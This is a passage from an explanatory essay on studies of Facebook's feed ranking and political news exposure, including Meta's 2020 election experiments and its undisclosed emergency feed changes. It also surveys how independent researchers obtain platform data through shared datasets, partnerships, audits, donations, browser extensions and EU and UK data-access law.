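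According to figures that Iyer quotes, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what people saw in Facebook's ranked feed and 48.1% in the chronological feed. Cross-cutting sources supplied 20.7% of the ranked feed and 18.7% of the chronological feed. Ranking therefore increased both shares and reduced what people saw from moderate friends and mixed sources. In relative terms, the like-minded share rose by about 12% and the cross-cutting share by about 11%, so the balance between the two hardly changed.

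These percentages cover everything the sources posted, including family photographs, so they don't directly test the 2015 figures for hard news. For political content alone, Messing found in the paper's supplement that the ranked feed showed less from like-minded sources than the chronological one. González-Bailón and Lazer answered that the experiment was not designed to measure segregation across the whole platform, which is fair. They also wrote that the experiment had found that the algorithm increased like-minded posts more than it decreased cross-cutting ones, but the published percentages show an increase in both.

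The chronological feed had other, larger effects. People who had it spent much less time on Facebook. They saw more political content, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, and about half as much uncivil content. Yet the researchers found no significant change in how far apart people were on issues, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

The null result on attitudes is limited evidence that feed ranking has no effect on them. The experiment lasted only three months, during a presidential election, when political attitudes are hard to change. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends reshared. Messing cites a review by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who thought the data were too noisy to detect small effects that might build up over time.

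Removing an algorithm may also fail to undo its earlier effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. Moving people from a chronological to a ranked feed shifted their opinions in a conservative direction, but the opposite move had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Facebook users in 2020 had similarly spent years choosing friends, Pages and Groups on a site that recommended all three.

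### The emergency changes of 2020

The experiment had a further problem, which many readers learned of only in 2024. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and his co-authors had not mentioned these changes. People with the ranked feed were the comparison group, so the baseline had changed partway through the experiment.

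Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to count views of more than a thousand news sources in the year around the election. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and they argued that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of that difference.

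For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59, a reduction of 41%. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's amount by 24% for the whole experiment, a rough calculation suggests that it would have had about 78 units without them, a reduction of only 22%. The actual correction should be smaller, because the drop began nearly six weeks into the 13-week experiment. On these assumptions, ordinary ranking would still have shown people less untrustworthy news than a chronological feed, but the published figure exaggerates the difference.

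The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and election misinformation may have surged at the same time. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy sources by ratings of news outlets, whereas the experiment by Guess and his co-authors used users' records of posting misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are not public.

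Graham (2024) reports in *Is big tech harming society?* that Guess and his co-authors conceded their results "might have been different" under another version of the algorithm, but maintained that the findings stood. Meta said it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. *Science* published an editorial to draw attention to the problem, but its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

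The original authors have a point, because their experiment compared a chronological feed with the feed people had that autumn, and random assignment makes the comparison sound for that period. But it is misleading to quote the result as the effect of "Facebook's algorithm", because there was more than one. The same caution applies to González-Bailón and colleagues' study. About 90 of its 153 days fall in the period when Bagchi and colleagues saw the drop, so its figures for ranking mix the ordinary feed with the emergency one. This may partly explain why ranking seemed to favour liberal content, if the demoted posts came mostly from the conservative part of Facebook where the study found most of the misinformation.

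### Estimates with a date on them

Data from a longer period also suggest that the effect changes when Facebook changes the feed. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) tracked engagement with 1,231 news websites from January 2017 to December 2020. The ideological gap between the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with widened in two shifts, which the authors link to two major News Feed updates. The quality of the news declined both times, but total engagement rose in the first shift and fell in the second. The link to the updates rests only on timing, and the study scored ideology by website, so it would have missed any sorting between articles on the same site. The results are consistent with Shaw's finding that people favoured their own side's stories more after the January 2018 update.

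An estimate of the algorithm's effect should therefore specify a date and what the feed is being compared with. The 2015 study compared the feed with everything friends had shared, while the 2020 experiment compared it with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Even an unchanged algorithm could have a 5% effect in one comparison and almost none in the other. The modest effect that Lazer accepted in 2015 has held up in the sense that nobody has since shown that ranking removes most opposing news from Facebook feeds. No one can say whether the effect has grown or shrunk since 2014, because the later studies did not repeat the measurement on the same kind of user.

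Repeating the 2015 study would be even harder now. News has become less visible on Facebook, as the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates. González-Bailón and Lazer add that since 2020 Facebook has put posts selected only by the algorithm into people's feeds. In 2014 researchers could treat what friends had shared as the supply of news and measure how much of it ranking removed. When the algorithm also adds posts from strangers, it affects the supply itself, and a study that starts with friends' posts will miss that part of its influence.

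## Who can study a platform, and on whose terms

Lazer gave Facebook great credit for building a talented research group and letting it publish its work, including the 2015 study. But he wanted scientists to study these systems independently of the companies that run them, because someone would at times need to "speak truth to power". He warned that companies could withdraw outsiders' access to data and were arguably already reducing it. Eventually only Facebook's own researchers might be able to study Facebook, which he called "an unhealthy weighting of the dice of scientific exploration".

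Lazer's example was a change Facebook had made a week before his commentary appeared online to its API, the channel through which outside software could request user data. Academics could build an app, ask people to install it and collect their data with consent. Until 30 April 2015, apps using the old version of the API could also collect information about the friends of anyone who installed them. After that date, an app could identify only those friends who also used it, and most requests for other data needed Facebook's approval.

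Lazer accepted that the restriction benefited privacy. The friends had not agreed to anything, and their data was at risk. In 2018 Facebook estimated that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million people through an app built before the change. Most of them had never installed the app. Its creator was a university psychologist, which is also a reason to be careful about which researchers get data. But the restriction removed the information that outsiders needed to repeat the Facebook study, which starts with what people's friends share.

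### What outsiders could check

Bakshy and his co-authors disclosed that Facebook employed and funded them. They said the company had placed no restrictions on the study's design or publication, except that they had to follow its data policy and ethics review. They also archived aggregate data, including figures for the 500 most-shared websites, and the code for their analysis and news classifier.

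Outsiders could use this archive to check the final calculations, but they could not draw a different sample. Critics who objected that the study's users were unusual therefore could not find out how much the selection rules mattered. Outsiders also could not know whether Facebook had done other studies and kept them private.

Researchers have since tried several other routes to the evidence:

| Route | Who controls the data | What researchers can see | How access can end |
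|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dataset | The company | Totals for groups of users, blurred for privacy | The company stops supplying it |
| Partnership | The company | Whatever the company agrees to analyse, including experiments | The company declines another project |
| Audit with test accounts | The researchers | What the site shows to those accounts | The site blocks them |
| Data donation | Participants and researchers | Records that participants can share | The company closes the tool or changes the records |
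| Browser extension | Participants and researchers | The feed on a participant's computer | The site changes its code or blocks the extension |
| Legal request | The company, under a regulator | Data approved for a particular purpose | Regulators or courts narrow the right |

### Shared data and added noise

Social Science One, a programme launched in 2018, was meant to let academics analyse Facebook data without giving the company control over their findings. Its main dataset recorded how often different groups of users saw, clicked on and shared web links. Facebook protected individuals with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. In its standard form, the method guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by no more than a fixed factor.

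The noise limits what researchers can learn about stories with few views. Suppose the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1,000 views. That hardly matters for a story that two million conservatives saw, but for a local story with 1,500 conservative views, a typical error is two-thirds of the true figure. Comparing conservatives with liberals makes the problem worse because both counts contain noise, which raises the standard deviation of the difference to about 1,400.

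Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 study, was the programme's technical lead from 2018 to 2020. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, he wrote that the programme's way of sharing data, and differential privacy in particular, proved unsuitable for "ground-breaking research". In September 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook had also mistakenly left about half of its US users out of data it gave researchers. Academics had already used the data by then, and they depended on the company to correct it.

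### Partnership with Meta

Messing and another Facebook researcher, Annie Franco, argued that academics should work directly with the company's researchers. Messing wanted to keep Facebook's communications and policy staff from interfering with how authors interpreted or published their results. He recommended that researchers register their analyses in advance, partly because this makes it harder to leave out unwelcome findings.

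Meta, Facebook's parent company, adopted this model for its study of the 2020 US election. A supplement to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, one of the project's 2026 papers, describes the terms. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for taking part. Two of them, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose 15 others, including Lazer, and Meta could not veto their choices. Designated academics had the final say over each paper.

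Meta reviewed the proposed studies for legal, privacy and feasibility problems before any analysis began. After that, it could request changes to a paper only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal obligations. For the paper on deceptive networks, Meta asked the authors to clarify the company's policies on disabling and deleting accounts. The request seems minor, but it does not clearly fit either ground.

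Nine of the 19 academics listed for that paper disclosed that they had received direct research funding from Meta at some point. Lazer declared only that he had attended events where Meta or a related company paid for food, travel or lodging.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours observing the project as its independent rapporteur. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for future collaborations.

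The academics needed Meta's permission for both data and experiments. They could inspect code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses, but they did not have individual users' raw data on their own computers. Some wanted to design new changes to Facebook and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta refused. It also refused one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After a journal had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, as another team in the project was doing. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether Meta had withheld something. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what else was possible.

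Meta also influenced which results appeared first. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments early, and they told Wagner they expected those papers to be among the least likely to find large effects. Starting there was also reasonable because experiments were quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. But the first headlines, in 2023, were mostly about how little changing the feed had affected people's attitudes.

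The case for the partnership is that researchers could not otherwise have changed so many people's feeds, surveyed them repeatedly and linked their answers to what they saw. Wagner accepted this. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made a stronger claim in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, writing that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". That is an exaggeration, because although the academics controlled what the papers said, Meta controlled the data and decided which experiments were possible.

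The partnership was still producing papers nearly six years after the election. On 29 July 2026, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, including Lazer, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* on sources that repeatedly published misinformation. They found that the average user saw little content from these sources and that a minority of users saw most of it. In a multimonth experiment, they cut participants' exposure by about 70%, with no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

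Only a platform could have run that experiment, but the experiment depended on the platform's definitions. In a commentary that UTS republished on its website, the computer scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had twice caught it posting false content, so false posts they missed did not count. The change also removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook participant saw each day, and the emergency measures had already reduced such content in everyone's feed.

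Even Meta could not easily repeat the study now, because the company ended outside fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Rizoiu quotes the researchers as saying that the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" there. Access to data is therefore only part of the problem, since a company can also stop producing the records a study relies on.

### Collecting data from outside

Lazer had already helped study large websites without their cooperation. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Lazer and colleagues had 200 people run the same Google searches and compared their results with those of fresh control accounts. Two control accounts can get different results even at the same moment, so the researchers used those differences to estimate the noise. On average, they attributed differences in 11.7% of results to personalisation. They then created accounts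 that differed in one characteristic at a time, and found that only being logged in and the user's internet address, which indicates location, had measurable effects.

*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), by the same group, applied similar methods to 16 shopping and travel sites and found personalisation on nine. Some users saw different prices, and others saw the same products in a different order. Lazer wrote in 2015 that the work had led to discussions with European Union regulators, so an outside audit can influence policy even when it can't show how a company's program works.

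Audits of this kind are harder on Facebook because a new account has no friends to fill its feed, whereas anyone can type the same query into Google. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), most audits of recommendation systems still infer what an algorithm does from its output, and they face technical, ethical and legal limits.

Platforms' terms generally forbid scraping, the automated copying of web pages. But US courts have repeatedly held that collecting public data while logged out does not break those terms, as *Social-HUMINT* (2026) explains. These rulings help researchers who study public posts but do little for those who study personalised feeds, which users see only after logging in.

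Researchers can instead ask users to donate their data. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) built a Facebook app through which 1,115 Americans shared lists of the public Pages and groups they followed. They sampled a tenth of the about 251,000 Pages and groups listed and used CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for searching public posts, to collect 193 million posts from January 2012 to July 2023. They estimated that 18% of the available content was political.

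Zaman and colleagues could link posts to the age, gender and ethnicity of the people who might see them, which CrowdTangle alone did not allow. But they could not see the ranked feed, or which posts reached anyone. They cite Meta's figures showing that posts from sources users followed made up only 30–40% of feed views in 2021–22. Their 18% figure therefore describes what people had subscribed to, which may differ considerably from what they saw.

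The study also needed Meta's permission at two points. Facebook had to approve the app's requests for data, and the posts came from CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta closed in August 2024. CrowdTangle's terms prevent the researchers from releasing the full collection of posts, so they plan to release account identifiers and code instead. Other researchers would have to find the posts again through Meta's newer Content Library, which requires an application.

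The National Internet Observatory, which Lazer helps lead at Northeastern University, is an attempt to make outside data collection permanent. With funding from the US National Science Foundation, it recruits volunteers who install a browser extension or phone app and answer surveys. The software records parts of what they see and do online, and approved researchers can apply to use the data. The standing panel saves each team from building its own software and recruiting its own participants. It also lets researchers follow the same people across several sites, which no platform can do with its own records alone.

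Browser extensions can change a feed as well as record it. In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to run an experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They did not need X's cooperation to run it, and Meta had not allowed the academics to devise this kind of test in 2020.

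The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method. When a participant opened X's "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices. It flagged posts with at least four. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or left the order unchanged. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it either added flagged posts or left the feed unchanged. The researchers measured ordinary use for the first three days and applied the changes for the next seven.

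Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

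Both intervals come close to zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two treatments had similar effects, although one cut exposure to flagged posts by 91% and the other raised it by 23%. The study can't show whether the changes last, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended.

The results do show that the 2020 experiments had not ruled out an effect of ranking on attitudes. Replacing a whole algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may offset others. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post and found an effect within ten days. They put their survey responses, engagement data and analysis code in the public archive Dryad, under *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, so others can check more than the summary tables.

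An extension can only rearrange posts that the site sends to the browser. Piccardi and colleagues could not access all of X's posts, so they took the extra hostile ones from other participants' feeds. They also had to ask people to use X in a desktop browser, so the study did not cover the phone apps.

Companies can object to extensions too. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook cited its privacy commitments to the US Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that those commitments did not prevent research in the public interest.

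Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, suggest using sites that let outsiders build parts of the service. On Bluesky, for example, researchers can create a feed with their own ranking and test it on people who choose to use it. This largely avoids the need for the platform's permission, but results from Bluesky may not apply to Facebook, which has different users, friendships and ranking.

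### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to publicly available data. Researchers who pass a vetting process can also get data that the public cannot see. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a repeat of the 2015 study on American users would not qualify.

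The right to public data took effect in 2023. The rules for vetted access came in July 2025, and the portal for requests opened that October, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). Researchers apply to national regulators, who check the researchers' independence and data protection plans. The platform can ask for changes to a request if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

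*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that platforms have rejected requests for public data by interpreting the law narrowly. Some also require researchers to submit drafts before publication, which could let the companies influence what researchers publish. The data researchers receive can differ from what ordinary users see on the site.

Researchers applying for vetted access must explain why they need particular data, but they may not know what a company holds until they have seen it. The 2025 rules therefore require companies to provide inventories of their data, although *Puppets or partners?* notes that the rules don't specify which categories of data must be available. The European Commission can pressure companies that resist. In 2025 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had restricted researchers' access too much.

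Britain is considering a different arrangement. In September 2026 an independent taskforce concluded that researchers there still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). It recommended clearer guidance on scraping for public-interest research and common standards for data donation. Its largest proposal was an independent body, established by law, that would approve researchers and manage secure access to platforms' data, so that academics would no longer need to negotiate with each company separately.

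The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets the government create a framework for such access, but the new body does not exist yet. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) says that decisions are still needed on the body's funding, governance and technical design.

### Privacy, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this data. A donated feed, like the old API, reveals posts by friends who did not agree to take part. Removing names may not protect them, because the text of a post can identify its author. EU privacy law therefore requires researchers to collect only what they strictly need, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains. Researchers can reduce the risk further by analysing sensitive records on secure systems and publishing only totals.

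These protections do not justify letting a company choose the questions or approve the conclusions. An independent body could check researchers' security and keep raw data inside a protected system, while researchers choose their own questions and reach their own conclusions. Secure access would also avoid some of the noise that made Social Science One's data hard to use, because researchers could work with accurate records and protect individuals when they publish.

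Cost is harder to deal with. Wagner thought producing more than a dozen papers across various countries would probably have required four times Meta's investment, though the project could have run fewer studies in more places. The academics' refusal to take Meta's money protected their independence, but it also favoured people whose universities could pay for assistants and publicity. A legal right to data does not remove this advantage. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes how researchers often need access to data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help to apply for access.
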